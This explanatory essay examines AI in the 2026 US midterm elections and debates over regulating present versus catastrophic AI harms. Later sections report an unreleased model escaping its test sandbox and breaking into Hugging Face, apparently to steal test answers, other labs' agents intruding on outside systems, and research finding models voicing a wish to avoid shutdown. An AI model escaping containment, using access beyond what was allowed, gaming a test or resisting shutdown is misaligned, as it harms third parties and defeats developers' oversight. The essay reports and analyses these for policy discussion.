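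Hendrix also raised the problem of false claims about individual candidates. Norden's argument is weaker here, because an accusation against one person need not follow a familiar theme. Two months later, on October 20, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. Early voting had begun there the day before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that the video had links to Russia and that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from it.

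Neither man had an answer to the problem of misleading official sources. Many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's tests led to CISA and Justice Department pages that the administration had taken down. Hendrix called the result an "information void" in his newsletter, *AI Meets the US Midterm Elections* (Hendrix, 2026). Norden feared that agencies people used to trust might go further and publish false claims, which chatbots could then cite as authoritative. Hendrix said social media platforms face the same difficulty. The standard advice to consult official sources works only while those sources are accurate. The risk is smaller for voting procedures because the relevant sites belong to states and counties.

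Hendrix also worried that chatbots would not cite enough reliable news. De la Fuente and colleagues offer some reassurance, since the models they studied relied mostly on government sites for practical questions and on news media for disputed claims. But they found no clear relationship between a model's citations and its accuracy, so better citations alone may not produce better answers.

Hendrix argued that AI companies were going "full speed ahead" with new products while "the cost gets turned over to the public," though he acknowledged that he might be showing a slight bias. Norden said this was a "massive concern" for him too. Election officials already hire security, harden their buildings and monitor social media for threats. In the Brennan Center's regular surveys, about 30 percent of them report threats, abuse or harassment because of their work.

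That share was already about one in three in 2023, when far fewer people used chatbots. The surveys show that the public bears the burden of a hostile information environment, but they contain no evidence that chatbots have made the harassment more common. Politicians' false claims and social media were enough to produce it. Nonprofits also do much of the testing of commercial AI products, a smaller burden that is easier to trace to AI companies. Norden said no AI company had consulted the Brennan Center before the brief came out, although those it then contacted were receptive.

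Norden was more hopeful about the officials. Many used to work in isolation, but the threats have pushed them to plan with the police, state technology offices, emergency managers and local lawyers. He thinks this has made the system more resilient, though he regrets the reason for it.

### What the companies promised

In February 2024 the largest technology companies signed an accord in Munich, promising to limit deceptive AI content in elections. By August 2026, as far as Norden could tell, the accord's website was gone, the text was hard to find, and nobody had recently reported on whether the companies were keeping their promises. He attributed this to a changed political environment in which companies were no longer held to account. Some companies kept some of the commitments in their own policies, and CyberScoop described OpenAI's plan for the midterms as building on them.

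Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote to technology companies in March to press for new commitments, recommending a list of measures, according to Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026). OpenAI arranged for the Associated Press to supply live vote counts and for Democracy Works, a nonprofit, to provide information about registration and polling places, according to Campaigns and Elections' *OpenAI Outlines Election Safeguards Ahead of Midterms*. OpenAI also promised invisible watermarks on images, security products for makers of voting systems, and briefings for state election officials. Norden believed that Anthropic worked with Democracy Works too, and he wanted chatbots generally to be humbler and send people to such sources.

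Google took a more cautious approach in search, at least for a time. During States United's study in February, it began replacing its written AI summaries with lists of links for many election questions. This avoided the risk of misstating a deadline in a summary but left voters without guidance on which link to trust. The share of responses that recommended an official state site fell from 55.6 percent to zero.

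In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. The case is evidence that a company can detect misuse of its own product, but outsiders can't tell how much it misses.

### AI-made advertising

Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that campaigns were using AI more freely and with fewer restrictions in 2026. Poor disclosure in political advertising had limited what Brennen and colleagues could conclude about 2024, and even a complete count of AI-made ads would not show whether the ads changed anyone's mind. Political ads had minimal effects in the experiments that Simon and Altay reviewed, and making an ad with AI does not obviously make it more persuasive. Two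 weeks after the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that basic questions about the technology's reliability and effectiveness were still open.

### Creating and distributing falsehoods

In 2024 Hendrix and his co-authors considered spreading falsehoods a greater threat than creating them. That distinction still fits advertising well, because a campaign can make a video cheaply with AI but has to pay to show it to people.

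Chatbots fit it badly because a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline both writes the falsehood and delivers it, without anyone having to post or share anything. AI search summaries do the same for a much larger audience, and Google runs both the search engine and the model. In the Talarico case, someone else made the video, but AI tools then restated its claims. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and once led the US intelligence center on foreign influence, argues that this gives an influence operation more credibility than a social media post could.

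Linzer told CyberScoop that information operations had entered a phase of "generative engine optimization," in which propagandists design material for chatbots to pick up. Earlier research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that this works best on topics with little authoritative information, so the federal pages that the administration removed are a more serious loss than a few broken links.

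So far the evidence supports revising the 2024 distinction but not reversing the ranking. Chatbots reject most familiar election falsehoods, which social media feeds do not, and nobody has published how many people saw the false answers about Talarico. But several remedies in the 2024 report, such as circuit breakers and moderators, act on posts that many people can see. They would not catch a chatbot's mistake, which may appear only once, to one person, in a conversation that outside researchers never see.

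## Who controls AI, and which risks should come first?

Only AI companies can see most of what their chatbots tell people. In June 2023, Barrett and Hendrix's *Safeguarding AI* listed eight risks and put this kind of secrecy first, together with the premature release of products, because both make the other risks harder to judge. The list also included disinformation, cyberattacks, fraud, privacy violations, bias, made-up facts and damage to the news business, but not human extinction.

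### The case for starting with present harms

About two weeks earlier, more than 350 AI executives, scientists and engineers had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Without dismissing this fear, Barrett and Hendrix argued that even people who share it should begin with existing products, because rules for those would give governments a starting point if something much more dangerous came along. They made the same case more briefly in *We must address the AI risks right in front of us today*, published in The Hill.

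Barrett and Hendrix treated social media as the example of what to avoid. By late 2017, when Congress began debating how to regulate the platforms, the companies had enough money and political influence to resist. Dozens of hearings through 2022 produced no law. Meta ran a long advertising campaign in favor of regulation while its lobbyists opposed specific proposals. Barrett and Hendrix were therefore wary when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for the government to license powerful models. Neither company planned to slow down in the meantime, and Barrett and Hendrix warned that the industry's support might waver once Congress was considering a real proposal.

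The comparison with social media is a good argument for acting early, but it is less helpful in deciding what to regulate. Social media did its damage through products that billions of people used, while some of the worst fears about AI concern systems that could cause harm before anyone sells them.

Barrett and Hendrix wanted Congress either to give the FTC more money, technical staff and explicit authority over digital industries, or to create a new agency. They borrowed Mark MacCarthy's plan for a regulator covering social media, search, online marketplaces, mobile apps and advertising technology, and extended it to the makers of general-purpose AI. Companies would have to disclose their training data and the techniques they use to stop models from explaining how to build bombs or mount cyberattacks, but only vetted researchers would see the most sensitive details. Barrett and Hendrix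 also called for a federal privacy law and more public computing power for research.

They asked companies to test systems mainly in the lab and to prove each one safe and effective for its intended use before releasing it, as drug makers must. They also thought companies should not release risky models whose behavior they could not explain. Taken literally, that would have kept every chatbot off the market, because nobody could fully explain a large language model in 2023.

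Barrett and Hendrix relied on Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, to justify leaving superintelligence for later. Newport accepted that superintelligent AI might be a looming threat, but he was confident that "it won't be in the form of a large language model," which works by predicting the next word. One expert's forecast was weak support for ranking the risks this way, and Barrett and Hendrix also reported a finding that weighed against it. Researchers at Anthropic had found that training with human feedback could make models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Models could not act on such statements at the time, but Barrett and Hendrix wrote that the same impulse would be far more troubling in a future system able to act in the physical world.

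### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

In May 2025 OpenAI began offering to help other countries build data centers and fund AI startups. It promised them "democratic AI," meaning AI developed and used in ways that protect long-standing democratic principles. It said the best way to spread such AI was to work closely with the US government. The next day, Altman told a Senate committee that he wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to services like ChatGPT. His colleague Chris Lehane told Axios that countries would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

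There is a serious case for this. Many governments cannot build advanced models themselves, so they will depend on a foreign supplier. A data center on their own soil gives them more control over their data than one abroad. If the main alternative is a company that answers to the Chinese Communist Party, a supplier that faces independent courts and a free press may be the safer choice.

In *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, Hendrix (2025) doubted that OpenAI could stand for democracy when it was so close to President Trump and democracy was faltering in the United States. The day after Trump's inauguration, Altman announced Stargate, a $100 billion data center project, at the White House and told the president that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you."

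Hendrix also rejected the idea that countries had only two options. Europeans were planning their own technology, India hoped to offer a third option, and the success of the Chinese application DeepSeek suggested that advanced models might become commodities that no country could dominate.

Hendrix left the harshest criticism to others. Marietje Schaake, a Stanford scholar and former member of the European Parliament, accused American technology companies of helping to unravel an international order based on the rule of law. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology raised the more practical problem of how a company that does business with foreign governments will protect human rights when those governments make demands.

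These are good reasons not to treat a supplier's nationality as proof of democratic accountability. They are weaker reasons to think a country would be better off buying elsewhere, because Hendrix did not compare OpenAI's offer with a Chinese one or explain what would make an AI system democratic. He ended by asking whether "state-sanctioned AI development" would serve democratic ideals or merely export Silicon Valley's business model in the name of patriotism. His phrasing suggests fairly clearly that he expected the latter, but he wrote only that OpenAI "may find" it has betrayed its principles.

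### What Hendrix endorses and what he only asks

Hendrix has discussed the power of AI companies in many interviews, usually with guests who take stronger positions than he does. In Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, for example, he spoke to critics of the culture of AI safety research.

In *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official who led the work on the EU's main privacy law. Nemitz and his co-authors blame today's concentration of power on three decades of under-regulation. Nemitz calls AI a "power technology" and thinks people should judge it together with the ideology of those who profit from it.

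Hendrix agreed with the book's observation that AI's creators tell the public both that the technology will make the future unknowable and that it is the way to control that future. "That feels very true to me," he said. In his questions, he also assumed that the United States was sliding toward authoritarianism. When Nemitz said he hoped Congress would regulate technology again, Hendrix expressed doubt, wondering whether Americans were capable of it or now saw these firms as "vehicles for empire." He quoted the book on under-regulation and asked Nemitz to comment.

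Hendrix also asked Nemitz why he objects to "evidence-based" legislation. Nemitz replied that if lawmakers must wait for observed harm from a fast-moving technology, they will act only after the catastrophe. He would let them rely on sound reasoning about what a technology could do. The catastrophe he has in mind is the end of democracy, and he rejects claims that AI will replace human judgment. But his argument applies equally to loss of control over AI, and it is in tension with Hendrix's advice to begin with present harms.

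Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) make a more sweeping claim in *How AI Destroys Institutions*. They argue that AI systems erode expertise, short-circuit decisions and isolate people from one another, and they call current systems "a death sentence for civic institutions." Hendrix (2026) introduces his interview with them, *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, by explaining their view that this happens even when AI works exactly as its makers intend. He does not say whether he shares that view.

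If they are right, much of what Barrett and Hendrix proposed would fail. In a response to the paper, Andrew Perlman reads it as saying that these problems are features of the technology that better governance cannot fix, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* That claim looks too strong, at least for elections. The chatbots that rejected every conspiracy theory in the Brennan Center's tests were helping to protect an institution, even though they got details wrong.

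### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 the debate about loss of control gained a real example. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off. The model broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain such tests, and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, it was trying to steal the answers to the test.

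Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that in the weeks before the breakout, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had intruded on other organizations' systems.

Anirudh Dinesh, in Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times*, blames the Hugging Face case on a chain of poor human decisions rather than a rogue AI, and calls for better engineering. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats it partly as a security failure and partly as misalignment, meaning AI behavior that departs from what its developers intended. These explanations are compatible, because engineers left a security weakness and the model exploited it without anyone telling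 it to.

### Governments and voters respond

By September, leaders were discussing the subject at the United Nations. The list of speeches in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) begins with Secretary-General António Guterres, who warned of an "extraordinary transfer of power" from governments to a few companies and individuals. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted independent countries to pool computing power and build a shared open-source model so that they would not become "vassals" of either superpower. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme of control." Hendrix did not take a side, though his introduction to the newsletter named the concentration of tech power as a theme of the week.

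In October, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026. Across the polls, 55 to 77 percent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | What it asked | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, Sept. 24–27 | Should US companies stop or slow work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or go faster? | 77% stop or slow down | Not published | Not published |
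| Economist/YouGov, Oct. 2–5 | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly | 82% | 59% |
| AP-NORC, Sept. 24–28 | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Fox News, Jan. 23–26 | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov, Sept. 16–18 | Should US companies stop, slow down, maintain or speed up AI research and development? | 55% stop or slow down | 68% | 41% |

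The wording probably explains much of the gap between the highest and lowest figures. Quinnipiac asked about a pause until someone could evaluate the systems' safety, while CBS asked about slowing down with no such condition. Fox's poll predates the Hugging Face break-in by six months, so the incidents cannot be the only cause of the worry. Hendrix described the respondents as American adults, but the Fox and Economist polls covered only registered voters. The pollsters did not ask in these questions what people were afraid of, so the results support more caution but don't show whether voters care more about extinction, jobs or fraud.

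Hendrix noted a Washington Post report that Democrats were using Trump's resistance to AI regulation against Republicans in the midterms. Democrats then won heavily. Marwick (2026) writes in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI* that curbing the "tech oligarchy" was a major concern for voters. The winning candidates for governor in Texas and senator in South Carolina had called for a moratorium on data centers, and Michigan's new senator had proposed a federal agency to regulate the most advanced models.

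Marwick also lists living costs, tariffs, abortion and the war on Iran among the reasons for the result, so the result is hard to read as a mandate on AI. The ballot measures restricting data centers, which passed by wide margins, are more direct evidence of voters' views on AI. But those voters may have been more concerned about electricity bills than about who governs AI models.

### Is talk of catastrophe a distraction?

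In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Four days later, in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Hendrix's former co-author Barrett (2026) called such talk a "misdirection play" that hides the executives' reluctance to regulate themselves and helps delay government oversight. He argued that by asking for national or global rules that may never come, they make themselves look like bystanders to a danger they are creating.

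Barrett drew on two explanations of the executives' motives. The writer Brian Merchant thinks they exaggerate AI's power to do good and harm in order to attract investors and customers. Newport thinks they sincerely hold strange beliefs about superintelligence, which happen to relieve them of responsibility for the damage their products already do. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers some support for Newport's view by tracing today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. If Newport is right, "misdirection" is the wrong word, because the executives believe what they say.

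A convenient belief can also be true. Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI" if it moves too fast for people to follow or intervene. Barrett would find it harder to explain away the concern of Yoshua Bengio, who addressed the same meeting. Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but he is an academic computer scientist and co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and he does not sell a chatbot.

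Amodei (2026) explained his alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also thought that a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face case, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over much of the internet's computing power and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei has unusual access to the technology and a large financial interest in it, and outsiders have little means of checking his forecast.

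Barrett's best argument is that Amodei could slow down his own company without waiting for anyone. Amodei answers that coordination would gain time without developers losing their commercial position or the United States losing its lead. He did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. That makes the company easier to check but does not slow it down, so Barrett's argument still holds.

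The charge that Amodei wants to avoid regulation is weaker. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of development. The right test is still the one Barrett and Hendrix recommended in 2023, which is to watch what companies do once there is a specific proposal.

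### The danger of giving governments control

Strict rules could also move power from companies to the state. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, told the UN that state control over AI gives governments "the power to limit what others may create." An official who can refuse a license can favor friendly companies, punish critics, or demand that a chatbot describe the government kindly. Large companies can also afford the lawyers and paperwork for a license more easily than startups can, so licensing may protect the firms it is supposed to restrain.

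The 2024 report does not address how to keep an administration from misusing a stronger regulator. That omission is particularly awkward for Hendrix now that he believes the US government is becoming authoritarian. Nemitz seemed to see the problem, since he hoped for an FTC that is "not under the thumb of the president," but Congress cannot guarantee that simply by giving the agency more authority. Barrett and Hendrix did recognize the danger for speech, and accepted that the government is not allowed to decide which posts stay up.

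Disclosure rules and independent evaluators carry less risk of abuse than licenses, because they let outsiders see what a company is doing without letting an official decide who may build AI. They are also weaker, because an evaluator who finds a dangerous model still needs someone with the authority to stop it.

### Would rules for present harms have covered the break-ins?

Barrett and Hendrix listed cyberattacks as a risk in 2023, so they foresaw the type of damage. But they were thinking of people who ask a model for malware, whereas nobody asked OpenAI's model to attack Hugging Face.

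Their main advice to companies, to test systems in the lab before release, would not have prevented it either, because OpenAI was already doing that. A ban on releasing unproven systems does not apply to an unreleased model. By 2026 a test had itself become a source of danger, although in 2023 the lab had looked like the safe place to find out what a model could do.

Their disclosure rules would have helped only a little. The items they listed, such as training data and the methods for filtering harmful content, do not include failed containment or near misses during testing. A duty to report those might have alerted someone outside OpenAI to the warning signs weeks before the breach. Existing law, which they wanted agencies to enforce more vigorously, also fits the case poorly. The main federal hacking statute is aimed at people who break in knowingly or intentionally. Hugging Face might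 have a better claim for negligence, but it could sue only after the damage was done.

Barrett and Hendrix's broadest proposal, a regulator with authority over general-purpose AI, holds up best. It could have set standards for how companies contain dangerous tests, if Congress had let it inspect their labs. Smith's licensing idea, which Barrett and Hendrix reported with some suspicion, included a duty to notify the government when testing starts. That duty would have come closer to covering the July incident than most of their recommendations.

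Newport's forecast has held up less well, because the agents that escaped were built on language models. They were not superintelligent, and he could fairly reply that an agent is a language model combined with other software. But Barrett and Hendrix had used his view to reassure readers that systems like ChatGPT were not close to behaving like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Three years later, a language model with the right tools was breaking into computers to get around an obstacle, which is uncomfortably close to what people had feared.

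The 2023 report's priorities made more sense at the time. Amodei himself thinks a slowdown would have achieved little then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The break-ins expose gaps in the rules Barrett and Hendrix proposed. But Congress never adopted their program, and the United States still has no comprehensive privacy law, for example, so the break-ins cannot show whether a country with an experienced AI regulator would have been better prepared.

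Barrett has since updated the list, and now wants companies to adopt testing standards strict enough to keep experimental models out of other people's servers. Such standards would directly address the July incident, but he proposed them two months after it happened. Nemitz identified this weakness in laws that wait for evidence. A policy of regulating present harms can expand to cover each new kind of accident, but only after one has happened. That delay may be acceptable for a breach that did little economic damage, but it would not be for the attack Amodei describes.

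Barrett and Amodei disagree much less about practical measures. Neither has a reason to oppose secure test environments, incident reports or outside evaluators, which would reduce ordinary security failures as well as the risk of losing control. They differ over speed. Barrett would take small steps toward regulation now, partly to prepare for "drastic pull-the-plug options" if those become necessary. Amodei wants limits on how fast AI can improve itself to be in place before anyone has seen the harm, because he doubts there will be enough time afterward.
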